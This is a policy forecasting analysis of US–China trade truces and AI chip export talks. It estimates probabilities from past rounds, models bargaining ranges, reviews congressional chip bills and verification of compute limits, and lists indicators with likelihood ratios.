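The two official texts differ only in small ways. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the White House as writing that the next exchange would take place "by November 2026" and the Chinese government as writing "in November 2026". Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reports that the White House said both sides would call the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name, but the Chinese text calls it AI.

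Neither government had to give up anything it valued. They did not say publicly what counts as an incident or what notice each would give the other. In mid-November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that the governments still had not said who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert, and that the promised meeting had not yet happened. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, also set a limit in advance, writing that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*).

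An earlier AI dialogue moved slowly after a similar start. President Joe Biden and Xi agreed in November 2023 to hold government talks on AI. Officials met in Geneva six months later, and no second round followed before Biden left office. A foreign-ministry director-general led the Chinese delegation. That rank is below vice-minister, so the meeting would have failed this report's test for a dialogue. Even after leaders agree to talks, a forecaster still has to ask when officials will meet and who will attend.

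### Truce deadlines: 80%

The truce has reached three deadlines. The governments extended it in August 2025, replaced it with the Busan deal before the November 2025 deadline, and extended it again in November 2026. The raw share is 100%, but three cases cannot justify certainty about a fourth. Laplace's rule of succession, named after the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, gives a less extreme estimate:

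P(success next time) = (s + 1) ÷ (n + 2)

Here n is the number of past cases and s is the number of successes. Three successes in three cases give (3 + 1) ÷ (3 + 2) = 80%. This is the same as adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record.

The formula follows from two assumptions. Every deadline has the same unknown chance p of success, and the forecaster initially considers every value of p between 0 and 1 equally likely. The chance of three successes in a row is p³, so after seeing them she weights each value of p by p³. The weighted average is ∫p⁴dp ÷ ∫p³dp, with both integrals running from 0 to 1, or (1/5) ÷ (1/4) = 4/5. This 80% is a rough starting point, because the same assumptions leave a 5% chance that p is below 47% (0.47⁴ is about 0.05).

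The count also covers a slightly different question from the one about January. The 2025 deadlines mainly concerned tariffs. In November 2026, for the first time, both governments also had to keep export controls suspended, and the January question depends on those controls. The count also includes replaced truces as successes, but the criteria for an "extended truce" mention only longer suspensions. Anyone who uses the 80% for the January question should decide in advance that permanently withdrawing the suspended measures also counts as an extension.

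### Ruptures during a truce: 27%

A truce can break down between deadlines. Here, a rupture means that one government imposes a new restriction, the other retaliates or accuses it of breaking the truce, and the two then need a new deal to resolve the dispute. There have been two ruptures since the Geneva truce of May 2025, one over design software and minerals that spring and one over the Affiliates Rule and rare-earth controls that autumn.

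From Geneva to 6 December 2026 is about 19 months. Two ruptures in 19 months make a rate of 0.105 a month, or 0.316 in three months. That second figure is an expected number of ruptures, not a probability, because there could be more than one. If ruptures arrive at random at a constant rate, the chance of at least one in t months at a monthly rate r is:

P(at least one) = 1 − e^(−rt)

This gives 1 − e^(−0.316) = 27% for three months and 11% for the five weeks (about 1.15 months) to 10 January.

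The dispute of November 2026 does not count as a third rupture under the definition above. Beijing called the rule on rented compute a breach, but no new deal has been needed so far. Counting the dispute would raise the rate to 3 ÷ 19 = 0.158 a month. The chance of at least one rupture would then be 17% by 10 January and 1 − e^(−0.474) = 38% over three months, which is 11 percentage points higher than if the dispute is left out.

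Even without that doubt, two events are too few to estimate the underlying rate precisely. With two observed events, a standard 90% confidence interval for the expected number runs from about 0.36 to 6.3, which corresponds to a chance of rupture of about 5% to 63% over three months.

The two governments can still meet a deadline after a rupture. The rupture of October 2025 came a month before a deadline, which they met with a broader truce than the previous one. Multiplying the 80% for an extension by the chance of no rupture would therefore be a mistake, because the three deadlines in the count already include whatever ruptures came before them.

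### Joint texts that relax AI chip controls: 8%

Only three of the ten rounds (Phase One, Geneva and Stockholm) produced a joint text, and none of the three relaxed a control on AI chips. The ZTE settlement and the London framework relaxed export controls on other goods, but neither was a published agreement between the two governments.

Busan is the hardest case to code. Both governments said that Washington would suspend the Affiliates Rule, and matching summaries can count as a joint text. But the rule concerned which buyers needed licences, and the limits on AI chips stayed in force. On a strict reading, none of the ten cases counts, and Laplace's rule gives an estimate of (0 + 1) ÷ (10 + 2) = 8%. If Busan counts, the estimate is (1 + 1) ÷ (10 + 2) = 17%.

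The 8% estimate is for a single round. If there are three more rounds by the end of June 2027, Laplace's rule gives a 3 in 14 chance, or 21%, that at least one produces such a text. That seems much too high. The rule starts from a 50% chance for any event, even one with no precedent, and ten cases are too few to outweigh that. Washington rarely puts its security controls into joint documents, so a forecaster has good reason to start from a lower probability.

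Relaxation without a joint text has been more common. There have been two possible cases in the 19 months since Geneva, the H20 licences and the easing of policy on the H200. At that rate, the chance of at least one more by 30 June 2027, nearly seven months away, is about 51%. But only the H200 easing clearly meets the criteria for this event, because BIS licensed the H20 without publishing a new policy. Counting only that case gives a chance of about 30%. Both figures assume that the conditions of 2025 and early 2026 persist, although Washington has since tightened its controls.

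### Older and wider comparisons

Because there are so few direct cases, a forecaster may draw on other negotiations over technology, weapons or sanctions. These provide more cases, but each resembles the US–China talks in only some respects.

In the 1986 semiconductor agreement with the United States, Japan promised to stop selling chips abroad below cost and to open its own market. A confidential side letter referred to a 20% share of the Japanese market for foreign producers within about five years. Americans treated this as a promise, Japanese officials as an expectation. Within seven months of signing, President Ronald Reagan announced 100% tariffs on $300 million of Japanese goods, saying Japan had not complied. The foreign share reached 20% only at the end of 1992.

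The agreement with Japan shows that governments can sign a deal on semiconductors and then dispute its meaning for years. It is a poor guide to whether the United States would sign one with China. Japan was an ally that depended on American protection, and the United States wanted to sell it more chips. The dispute with China is about chips that the United States refuses to sell.

CoCom, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, is closer in purpose. The United States and its allies used it to restrict sales of advanced technology to the Soviet bloc and China from around 1950 until 1994. Members revised the lists of controlled goods among themselves, and often dropped older technology as newer generations appeared. They relaxed the rules for China in the 1980s, when Washington saw it as a partner against Moscow. No well-known relaxation came through a joint text with the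 Soviet Union. CoCom therefore supports the higher estimate for relaxation by Washington alone. But the Soviet Union had no equivalent of China's hold over critical minerals, and its economy was far less tied to America's, so it had less to offer in exchange for technology.

Arms control treaties are the best comparison for a binding, verified limit on compute. The first agreements from the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks took about two and a half years, from late 1969 to May 1972. The treaty on intermediate-range missiles took six years, and the first Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty took nine. New START, signed in 2010, took about a year, but its negotiators could build on decades of earlier work. Negotiators finished the 1963 treaty against nuclear tests in the atmosphere in under two weeks in Moscow, but they had been working on a test ban since 1958, and they left out underground tests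 because they could not agree on inspections.

Washington and Beijing have not begun to negotiate a cap on compute, so signing a verifiable one by 30 June 2027 would be faster than any of these precedents. A starting estimate well below 1% is reasonable. Even that may be too high, because AI chips are small commercial products spread across private data centres, which makes them harder to count than government-owned missile silos that satellites can see. But deep rivals have accepted intrusive arms control inspections once both sides saw a benefit.

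Sanctions studies contain many more cases. Hufbauer, Schott, Elliott and Oegg's *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered* (2007) judged about a third of some 200 cases at least partly successful, including about half of those with modest goals. Pape's *Why Economic Sanctions Do Not Work* (1997) re-examined an earlier version of the data, which claimed 40 successes in 115 cases. It accepted only 5 of them, lowering the success rate from 35% to 4%. Most of the gap comes from how each study defines success and how much credit it gives sanctions when military force was also involved.

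These studies are about whether economic pressure wins concessions, which also matters in the US–China talks. But in most of their cases, a large economy pressured a much smaller one, whereas China can retaliate with its own restrictions. Also, American officials value chip controls mainly for denying China technology, so a control can serve its purpose without winning a concession. For both reasons, neither the 34% nor the 4% success rate estimates the chance of a chip deal. The studies' finding that small demands succeed more often than large ones is more useful.

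### How the counts can mislead

The three successful deadlines are closely connected, so they provide less evidence than three independent cases would. Trump and Xi were in power at each one, Bessent and He led the economic talks throughout, and each deadline arose from the last extension. If the three cases carry only as much information as one and a half independent ones, Laplace's rule gives (1.5 + 1) ÷ (1.5 + 2) = 71%, instead of the 80% for three independent cases. The figure of one and a half is a guess, but any overlap lowers the estimate. The overlap also means that a single change, such as a sudden falling-out between the presidents, could upset several forecasts at once.

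The choice of reference class can affect a forecast more than the arithmetic does. Each row below gives an answer to one of the earlier questions based on a different set of cases.

| Question | Cases counted | Arithmetic | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truce extended at the next deadline | Only deadlines when both sides had suspended export controls: 1 of 1 | 2 ÷ 3 | 67% |
| Truce extended at the next deadline | Deadlines since 2018, adding March 2019: 4 of 4 | 5 ÷ 6 | 83% |
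| Rupture within three months | Only Geneva to Busan: 2 in 5.6 months | 1 − e^(−1.07) | 66% |
| Rupture within three months | Only since Busan: none in 13 months, treated as half an event | 1 − e^(−0.115) | 11% |
| Rupture within three months | Adding the two truces of 2018–19: 4 in 25 months | 1 − e^(−0.48) | 38% |

Trump and Xi agreed to a 90-day tariff truce in December 2018, and Trump extended it when it ran out in March 2019. Ten weeks later, the talks broke down and he raised tariffs. The extension counts as a success here, although it brought little stability.

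A forecaster can get an 11% chance of a rupture by counting only the period since Busan, or 66% by counting only the period before it, so she can choose whichever period supports what she already expects. To avoid this, she should write down her rule for including cases before she calculates the rate, then report the results under two or three other reasonable rules. She could reasonably give the period since Busan more weight, because the present truce began there and both sides now have more to lose. But she should state that reasoning and apply it to the deadlines too, which would leave her with just one case.

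The ten rounds in the first table also overrepresent successful talks, because talks that produce something are more likely to be given a name. The table leaves out the round that collapsed in May 2019, and would be a poor basis for estimating how often talks produce any result.

Counting announcements as compliance causes a bigger error. Nine of the ten rounds produced a promise that outsiders could check, but it is too early to judge most of what came out of the Washington round. The parties fully kept their promises from three of the other eight rounds (ZTE, Stockholm and Madrid). Counting announcements would score all eight as successes and, by Laplace's rule, give the next deal a 90% chance. Counting only promises kept in full gives (3 + 1) ÷ (8 + 2) = 40%. The right figure depends on whether later compliance matters to the question. It matters for chip deliveries but not for another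 extension of the truce, where the official notices are themselves the outcome.

Forecasting from past talks, however carefully they are counted, assumes that future ones will be similar. Reuters quoted Even Rogers Pay of the consultancy Trivium China as saying that the "low-hanging fruits have been harvested". If she is right, the easy bargains that make up most of the record are running out, and the remaining issues are harder to settle.

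## What each government can concede

Talks can succeed only if at least one possible deal would leave both governments better off than no deal. Game theorists call the set of such deals the bargaining range. Neither government publishes its limits, so forecasters have to infer the range from what each side says it wants, what it has refused and what its laws allow.

### A small example

Suppose Washington considers letting Chinese companies rent a large block of compute for a year in exchange for guaranteed mineral shipments from Beijing. Beijing values the compute at $10 billion, and Washington estimates the damage to American security at $6 billion. If a guarantee costs Beijing exactly what it is worth to Washington, any guarantee worth between $6 billion and $10 billion benefits both. At $8 billion, each side gains $2 billion.

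The two governments may still fail to agree. Each has a reason to hide its limit. Washington might hold out for $11 billion, for example, because it wrongly thinks Beijing would pay that much. James Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) gives such private information as one main reason states miss bargains that would benefit both sides. Another is that states cannot bind themselves to keep their promises.

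The range can also disappear. Suppose the Chinese companies want to buy the chips instead of renting them. Washington can cut off a rental if relations collapse, but it cannot recall chips from a Chinese data centre. Suppose it estimates the damage at $6 billion if relations stay calm and $16 billion if they collapse, and considers the two equally likely. Its expected loss is 0.5 × $6 billion + 0.5 × $16 billion = $11 billion, which is more than Beijing will pay. Beijing would probably pay more to own the chips than to rent them, but a deal is possible only if it would pay at least $11 billion.

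Weak promises have a similar effect. In the rental example, if Washington expects to receive only half of any minerals that Beijing guarantees, it needs a promise of $12 billion to cover its $6 billion loss. Beijing intends to keep its promise, so it counts the full cost and will promise at most $10 billion. With these figures, a deal is possible only if Washington expects to receive at least 60% of what Beijing promises (6 ÷ 10).

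Governments can reduce this problem by exchanging concessions in small instalments, so that a government that cheats gains little and loses the remaining concessions. The truce's renewable suspensions work roughly this way.

Legislatures also limit what governments can concede. In *Diplomacy and Domestic Politics* (1988), the political scientist Robert Putnam described international negotiation as a two-level game, in which leaders bargain with a foreign government and with their own legislatures, parties and industries at the same time. He called the terms that could win enough support at home a "win-set". A deal is possible only where the two countries' win-sets overlap. For example, if Congress forbids renting AI compute to Chinese companies, US negotiators cannot offer it in exchange for minerals.

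A milder limit can help the president. If Congress would accept the rental only for at least $9 billion in minerals, he can refuse an offer of $7 billion and Beijing will believe him. Thomas Schelling argued in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that a negotiator may get better terms when the other side can see that he is constrained, but that the same constraint can also prevent a deal.

| Situation | Least Washington can accept | Most Beijing will pay | Is a deal possible? |
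|---|---|---|---|
| Rental, with trusted promises | $6 billion | $10 billion | Yes |
| Sale of chips that Washington cannot recall | $11 billion | $10 billion | No |
| Rental, with half of the promised minerals expected | $12 billion | $10 billion | No |
| Rental, with a minimum set by Congress | $9 billion | $10 billion | Yes, but on fewer terms |
| Rental, with a ban by Congress | No amount | $10 billion | No |

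### Is selling chips a concession?

American officials and experts disagree about whether chip sales to China harm the United States. David Sacks argued for the sales as the White House's AI and crypto "czar". *Congress Enters the Chip Wars* (Khawam, 2026) describes Sacks's theory that Washington keeps some leverage over Chinese AI if it runs on American chips, whereas strict controls hand the Chinese market to domestic chipmakers such as Huawei and Cambricon. American companies also earn revenue from the sales, and the Treasury collects its 25% tariff.

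Chinese sales made up only about 2% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in the quarter to October. A 25% tariff on all $2.4 billion of those sales would have raised $600 million. Because worldwide demand exceeds its supply, Nvidia could probably replace much of the lost Chinese revenue by selling to other customers.

The argument that American chips would take customers from Huawei is more serious. The best evidence for it is that Chinese officials hold back imports of these chips partly to protect domestic chipmakers, which suggests that they expect the same effect. Whether it would happen depends on how scarce chips are in China. If Huawei can sell every chip it makes, American chips add to China's compute without reducing Huawei's sales.

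Scarcity seems to be the stronger factor for now. Khawam reports that Chinese firms have said they want millions of American chips. The January rule's cap on shipments would let China buy the equivalent of nearly 900,000 H200s, about twice what Chinese factories were expected to produce in 2026. If Chinese buyers still bought all domestic output, imports at the cap would triple the year's new supply. The Hopper chips that Nvidia sold in the quarter to October, perhaps 70,000 or somewhat more, would add about 15% to a year's domestic production. A small sale is therefore a much smaller concession than a sale up to the cap, even if both use the same kind of licence.

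Opponents of the sales worry first about military use. According to Khawam, Janet Egan and James Sanders of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, concluded that the certifications the January rule requires would be hard to verify. Buyers can move chips once they are inside China, and the Pentagon lists Tencent, one of the approved buyers, as a Chinese military company. Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026) reports that Nvidia has said the Chinese military has not bought its chips. But a Reuters review of tender documents, published in January 2024, showed that Chinese military bodies had bought small batches of restricted Nvidia chips from little-known suppliers.

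Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, gave a different defence when he testified to the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December, saying the company had argued that China's military was unlikely to depend on American technology (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). That is plausible for weapons that must work in a war, when supplies and software updates could stop, but less convincing for research, code-breaking or planning, where a few thousand chips would be useful for years.

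The other argument against selling chips is that they are the United States' clearest lead. Matt Pottinger, a former deputy national security adviser, calls China's lack of advanced chips the "central bottleneck" that keeps it from overtaking the United States in AI. FDD Action (2026), a lobbying group that favours tighter controls, quotes Lin Junyang, then one of Alibaba's AI leads, as saying that American compute may be "one to two orders of magnitude larger than ours" (10 to 100 times as large). The range is too wide to serve as a measurement, and Lin worked for a company that wants more chips, but his remark still carries some weight because he was describing his own country's weakness at a conference in Beijing.

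Chris McGuire, who worked on the National Security Council under Biden and is now at the Council on Foreign Relations, concludes that the United States should not sell China any AI chips. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, has compared such sales to "selling nuclear weapons to North Korea". Anthropic has a commercial interest in the controls because it competes with Chinese developers, while Nvidia has a commercial interest in loosening them.

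The evidence from 2026 favors the opponents' case in the short term, because Chinese developers do not have enough chips and Beijing limits how far imports can displace Huawei. Sacks's argument may be stronger over a decade, if a protected home market gives Huawei the money and customers it needs to catch up.

The dispute between Sacks and McGuire makes it hard to say what Washington would accept in return for allowing chip sales. If Sacks is right, the United States gains from each sale and needs no concession in return, so Beijing has no reason to offer minerals. If McGuire is right, hardly any quantity of minerals would be enough. A forecaster who averages the two views and assumes Washington would accept a moderate concession may describe a position that nobody there holds. Estimating which view is likely to prevail by the date in question is more useful.

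### Why Beijing asks for relief but turns chips away

Chinese officials complain about US chip controls but also discourage companies from buying the chips that Washington offers. These positions are compatible because the controls also cover chipmaking machines and components, which would help China produce more of its own chips. Imports of finished chips reduce demand for Chinese ones. In August 2025, the Financial Times reported that Chinese officials wanted Washington to ease controls on high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory used beside the processor in AI chips. Huawei needs this memory to make more AI chips.

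Beijing also has reason to doubt that American supplies would last. A Chinese company that built its data centres around Nvidia's chips and software would be exposed to another reversal like the one over the H20. Washington cannot make a binding promise to keep supplying chips, because a president who licenses them this year cannot stop Congress or his successor from cancelling the licences.

Some analysts think Beijing is mainly holding out for a better offer. It discouraged purchases of the H20, and within months Washington approved the far more powerful H200. When Beijing hesitated again, McGuire called its refusal "almost certainly a negotiating tactic", Khawam reports. AJ Kourabi of SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, thinks China wants to become self-sufficient and get the best available chips in the meantime. Wei Shaojun, vice-chairman of the China Semiconductor Industry Association,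 similarly told state media in January that "the purpose of importing is to catch up better".

Kourabi's explanation best fits the rest of 2026. Beijing allowed the H200 mainly for training and favoured Chinese chips for running finished models. If it had only been bargaining for a better chip, it would have had little reason to separate the two uses so carefully.

The refusals hurt Chinese developers. At a summit hosted by Tsinghua University in January, Alibaba's top AI scientist said there was at most a 20% chance that a Chinese company would lead the world in AI within five years, mainly because of the compute shortage. China therefore also faces a two-level game, although its legislature has no independent veto. Technology companies want more imported chips, chipmakers want protection from those imports, and Xi has to choose between the two groups or ration imports.

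Beijing may therefore value a large offer of H200s at much less than the market price. If it valued the compute in the earlier example at $4 billion instead of $10 billion, there would be no bargaining range even with perfect trust and no interference from Congress. Relief on machines, memory or rented compute would be worth more to Beijing, but American officials are more reluctant to give it.

Beijing's main concession, faster mineral licensing, is easier to make because Beijing can slow the licences again at any time and so gives up little permanently. For the same reason, American negotiators cannot treat a promise of minerals as equal to chips that have already arrived in China.

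### Why a mutual limit on compute is harder

The seller and the buyer can both observe a chip sale, and they can carry it out in instalments. Under a limit on compute, each government would have to be confident that the other had no large undeclared data centres.

The two sides would first have to agree on a limit for each country's compute. If the United States has 10 units of compute and China has 1, which is the lower end of Lin's range, a freeze at current levels would leave China with a tenth of America's compute for as long as the treaty lasted. An equal cap of 5 units would force the United States to switch off half of its chips while China's total could grow fivefold. Both governments might still prefer some cap to an unlimited race if they thought the race was dangerous enough, but neither has said it thinks so.

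Rivals have accepted unequal limits before. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited the battleship tonnage of the United States, Britain and Japan to a ratio of 5:5:3. American codebreakers had read Japan's instructions to its delegates, so the US negotiators knew that Japan would settle for three-fifths and held out for it. Japan came to resent the ratio, gave notice in 1934 that it would leave the treaty, and left two years later.

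Researchers have made some progress on how to check compliance. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker et al., 2025) describes six largely independent layers of verification. One relies on security features built into AI chips, two use monitoring devices attached to the chips, and three depend on people, for example through whistleblower protections. The layers overlap so that a cheat who defeats one might still be caught by another. But much of the technology does not yet exist or has not faced serious attempts to break it.

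In a typical scheme for a declared data centre, the owner states what each group of chips is doing, and monitoring devices record a tamper-proof digital fingerprint of the data that passes between them. Inspectors later choose some of the records at random and repeat the calculations behind them on computers that both sides trust. If the results don't match the fingerprints, the owner has lied about the work. The inspectors repeat the calculations in a sealed facility, so they don't need to see the model.

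Random checks are powerful because a few of them can cover a great deal of work. If a fraction f of the records is false and inspectors check n of them, their chance of finding at least one false record is:

P(detection) = 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If 2% of the records are false, 150 checks give a 95% chance of detection.

The formula covers only places that inspectors know about. A hidden site with 100,000 H200s would need roughly 130 megawatts for its servers and cooling, which would be hard to hide from satellites and from anyone who studied the power grid. A site with 1,000 chips would need about 1.3 megawatts and could pass for an ordinary factory. Chips are also hard to count. According to Mollman's report, Huang told senators, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it." If the largest seller doesn't know where all its chips are, a treaty would have to start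 from an incomplete inventory. China would also have to open the production records of Huawei and its suppliers, which it treats as sensitive.

Stricter limits require more intrusive inspections. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Scher, Abecassis, Barnett and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian nonprofit, contains a draft treaty. The United States and China would lead a coalition that restricts the size of training runs. Owners would have to declare any cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which fit in two servers. The paper acknowledges that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist.

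Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the UN Security Council in September 2025 that the United States would "totally reject" efforts by international bodies to control AI, a year before he set the same limit on the AI dialogue with China. Even without an international body, a treaty between the two governments would need Chinese or neutral inspectors in American data centres, and an administration that objects to UN oversight of AI is unlikely to welcome them. A cap therefore faces all of the obstacles in the earlier example, and its estimated probability by June 2027 remains well below 1%.

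### Three chip measures in one defence bill

Congress tried to restrict the president's freedom to sell chips in 2025 and failed. Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, proposed the GAIN AI Act, which would have required chipmakers to serve American customers before exporting to China. The Senate passed it as part of the annual defence bill. Negotiators dropped it from the final text after lobbying by the White House and Nvidia, Khawam reports. The January rule on the H200 keeps part of the proposal by protecting American customers' supplies.

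In 2026, Banks and his allies proposed a stricter bill, the AI Overwatch Act. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a version 42 to 2 in January, and three Republican and three Democratic senators introduced a companion bill in April. The companion bill, the US Senate's *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026), divides AI chips into two tiers.

The upper tier consists of "restricted" chips, which BIS cannot license for China. It includes chips with a total processing performance of 21,000 or more, which covers Nvidia's main Blackwell chips but not the H200. It also includes any data-centre chip first sold after 1 January 2026 with a performance of 4,800 or more. This second test would stop Nvidia from designing a weaker Blackwell for China, an idea Trump floated in August 2025.

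The H200 falls into the lower tier. BIS could still license it, but only after giving two congressional committees at least 30 days' notice and certifying that the buyer would not help China's military. The April text also required BIS to certify that a sale would not harm America's lead over China in total computing power. Any sale of AI chips to China narrows that lead slightly, so an official who read the requirement strictly could never approve one. *Banks Secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026), a release from the senator's office about the version in the July defence bill, lists other certifications but not this one.

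By then, the ban on the upper tier had also become temporary. Senators cut it from two years to 18 months, according to *Tech* (2026), a news item on Banks's website. If the bill becomes law around the end of December, the ban will last until about mid-2028, well past the June 2027 deadline for most of the forecasts discussed here.

Senator Tom Cotton's Chip Security Act would require exporters to track the location of advanced chips and report any that buyers divert or tamper with. A House committee approved a similar bill 42–0. The MATCH Act, led by Senator Pete Ricketts, would press allies to restrict more sales of chipmaking machines to China and extend American controls to any that refused, which would mainly affect Dutch and Japanese firms.

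An industry association whose members include Nvidia, AMD, OpenAI and Google asked congressional leaders in September to keep the tracking requirement out of the defence bill, Roll Call reports. It argued that even the impression of US government control would make customers distrust American products. There is some support for this in China, where the Cyberspace Administration cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking devices in exported chips when it summoned Nvidia in 2025. The Chip Security Act could therefore reassure Congress that licensed chips are safe to sell but make Beijing less interested in them.

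The three measures were part of a defence bill that had stalled in the Senate over the autumn until after the midterm elections. They gained momentum from an inquiry into Huang's relationship with a former Megaspeed executive, whom US officials accuse of links to Chinese intelligence. China denies the accusation, and Huang denies sharing sensitive information with her. On 3 December, Senator Tim Scott, the Republican who chairs the Banking Committee, approved the measures, the last lawmaker whose consent was needed (Faisal, 2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*). Scott opened his hearing with Huang the same day by telling senators "We are of one mind" on national security (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

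On 8 December, a senior House Republican released the text of the defence bill, which includes all three measures. Shepardson and Freifeld (2026), in *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*, reported that the House could vote on it that week. McGuire told them that the bill would ban Blackwell exports to China for 18 months and make the Commerce Department require licences for remote access to AI chips. He said that lawmakers had softened the MATCH Act but that it would still block several advanced tools that companies can now sell to China. Faisal describes a compromise under which foreign firms such as ASML would need American permission to service restricted machines in China but would not face an outright ban.

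The release of the text is important evidence because the GAIN AI Act never got that far. Both houses still have to pass the bill, and then either the president has to sign it or Congress has to override his veto. Defence bills reliably become law, even when a president objects. Trump vetoed one in December 2020 for reasons unrelated to chips, and Congress overrode him on 1 January 2021, two days before its term ended. A similar dispute this year would leave little time, because this Congress also ends on 3 January.

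Trump's position is less clear than Congress's. In January, Sacks replied "Correct" to a social media post that called the AI Overwatch Act an attack on presidential authority. By mid-July, the administration had not taken a public position on the three bills. Banks presents his measure as a way to write Trump's own ban on Blackwell sales into law, which would let the president sign it without admitting defeat. Neither Faisal nor Shepardson and Freifeld report that Trump has promised to sign. Even so, he looks much more likely to sign than to veto, since he had reportedly approved curbs on Nvidia three times and would have to block the whole defence bill to stop these.

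The final law could still leave the president some discretion. Khawam notes that the bill's January version gave him no power to waive the ban on top-tier chips, even in an emergency, and the Senate's April text has no waiver either. Forecasters should check whether the enacted law adds one, because a broad waiver would turn the ban into little more than a reporting duty. They should also check whether it keeps an April clause that would cancel all existing licences for covered chips and freeze new ones until the administration sends Congress an AI strategy. That clause would make large H200 deliveries by June 2027 much less likely.

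### What a binding ban would change

The bill would affect some American concessions far more than others.

| Possible US concession | If the bill becomes law | Could Washington take it back later? |
|---|---|---|
| Longer suspension of the Affiliates Rule | Still possible | Yes, by letting the suspension end |
| H200 licences | Possible after 30 days' notice to Congress | Only for chips that have not arrived |
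| Blackwell sales | Illegal until about mid-2028, unless there is a waiver | Not applicable |
| Easier access to rented compute | Possible through licences, but Commerce must keep the requirement | Yes, by cutting off access |
| Chipmaking machines | Illegal for several advanced tools | Partly, by refusing to service them |

An extension of the truce does not depend on any of the restricted items, so the bill does little direct damage to its chances. Beijing could still retaliate. In July the Chinese embassy condemned the three measures but also called the defence bill a domestic matter for the United States (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). That description would let Beijing object to the law without treating it as a breach of the truce, though it need not stick to that position.

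Washington has tended to trade away its newest restrictions, which made the November rule on rented compute a likely concession. But if the law obliges the Commerce Department to require licences for remote access, BIS could no longer simply repeal that rule as part of a bargain. It could still approve most applications, which would give Chinese companies access to more compute, but a forecasting question that requires a change in written policy would resolve to No.

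Congress would have little formal power over individual H200 sales. To block one, it would have to pass a joint resolution within the notice period, and probably override a veto. The procedure copies the one for arms exports, under which members have introduced about 300 resolutions of disapproval without ever blocking a sale, Khawam reports. The delay and publicity created by the notice period matter more than the power to block a sale. If the two presidents agreed on new H200 licences on 10 January, BIS could not issue them until about 9 February, and opponents would have a month to attack the sale.

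A ban on Blackwell sales would also make an American refusal more credible. Until now, Beijing could turn down one chip and hope for a better one, as when the H200 followed the H20. With the ban in force and no waiver, Trump could truthfully say that he had nothing better to offer before mid-2028. If Beijing has been holding out for Blackwell, it might then let in the H200s waiting in Hong Kong. If it is protecting Huawei, the ban gives it no reason to admit them, and might even lead it to restrict American chips further. A rise in approved imports soon after the bill becomes law would support McGuire's view that the refusals were a negotiating tactic.

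The expiry date weakens this effect, since Beijing could wait 18 months. But Congress can renew a ban, and such laws tend to last. In its defence bill for 1999, passed amid fears that China was acquiring American technology, Congress moved commercial satellites onto the stricter list of controlled weapons. It did not let the president move them back until its defence bill for 2013, but it kept the ban on exports to China.

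## Indicators that should change the estimate

The 80% base rate for the truce's next deadline is only a starting point. How far a piece of news should move it depends on the news's likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the news is if an extension is coming than if it is not. The calculation is easiest in odds, the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. An 80% chance means odds of 0.8 ÷ 0.2 = 4. The rule for updating is:

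prior odds × likelihood ratio = new odds

If a piece of news is twice as likely when an extension is coming as when one isn't, it doubles the odds of an extension. An 80% estimate, which is odds of 4 to 1, rises to 8 to 1, or 8 ÷ (8 + 1) = 89%. The same news would raise a 50% estimate to 67% and an 8% estimate to 15%. News that is less likely when an extension is coming lowers the estimate, and news that is equally likely either way leaves it unchanged, however dramatic it is.

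A signal should raise the estimate of a deal only if it is more common before deals than before failures. Friendly words at a summit are only slightly more common before deals. *Warm words, limited deals* (CNA, 2026) reports that Trump and Xi got on well in September. They got on well again in November, but the September summit came with an extended truce and the November one with nothing specific. Suppose the presidents speak warmly at 95% of summits that precede an extension and at 90% of those that precede a failure. The likelihood ratio is then 0.95 ÷ 0.90 = 1.06, which raises an 80% estimate to 81%.

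### Seven kinds of evidence

The table sorts the main indicators roughly by strength. Its likelihood ratios are judgements, because too few deadlines have passed to measure them. The low end of each range applies to the worst news of that kind and the high end to the best. "Truce" means an extension beyond 10 January 2027. "Chips" means that at least 50,000 licensed chips as powerful as the H200 reach mainland China by 30 June 2027.

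| Indicator | Where to find it | Truce | Chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal acts: published rules, suspension notices | The Federal Register, the US government's daily journal; numbered announcements on the Chinese Commerce Ministry's website | 0.05–20 | 0.2–5 |
| Costly acts: aircraft and soybean purchases, licences granted | US Department of Agriculture sales reports; Boeing's monthly order list; Chinese customs data | 0.6–1.8 | 0.3–4 |
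| Company guidance and filings | Filings with the US Securities and Exchange Commission; earnings calls | 0.9–1.1 | 0.4–2.5 |
| Meetings between Bessent and He Lifeng | US Treasury and Xinhua announcements | 0.4–1.6 | 0.8–1.3 |
| Chinese Commerce Ministry statements | The ministry's website and weekly press conferences | 0.6–1.2 | 0.8–1.1 |
| Splits between US agencies | News reports that cite unnamed officials | 0.8–1.2 | 0.6–1.4 |
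| Leaders' remarks | Official transcripts; Trump's posts on Truth Social | 0.8–1.2 | 0.8–1.3 |

Formal acts are the strongest evidence because they change what companies may do, and sometimes they are the outcome being forecast. The Affiliates Rule of September 2025 correctly signaled a rupture, and China's rare-earth controls followed ten days later. The January 2026 rule on the H200 was a poor predictor of deliveries. Before using a high likelihood ratio, a forecaster should check that the act concerns the same measure and date as the question.

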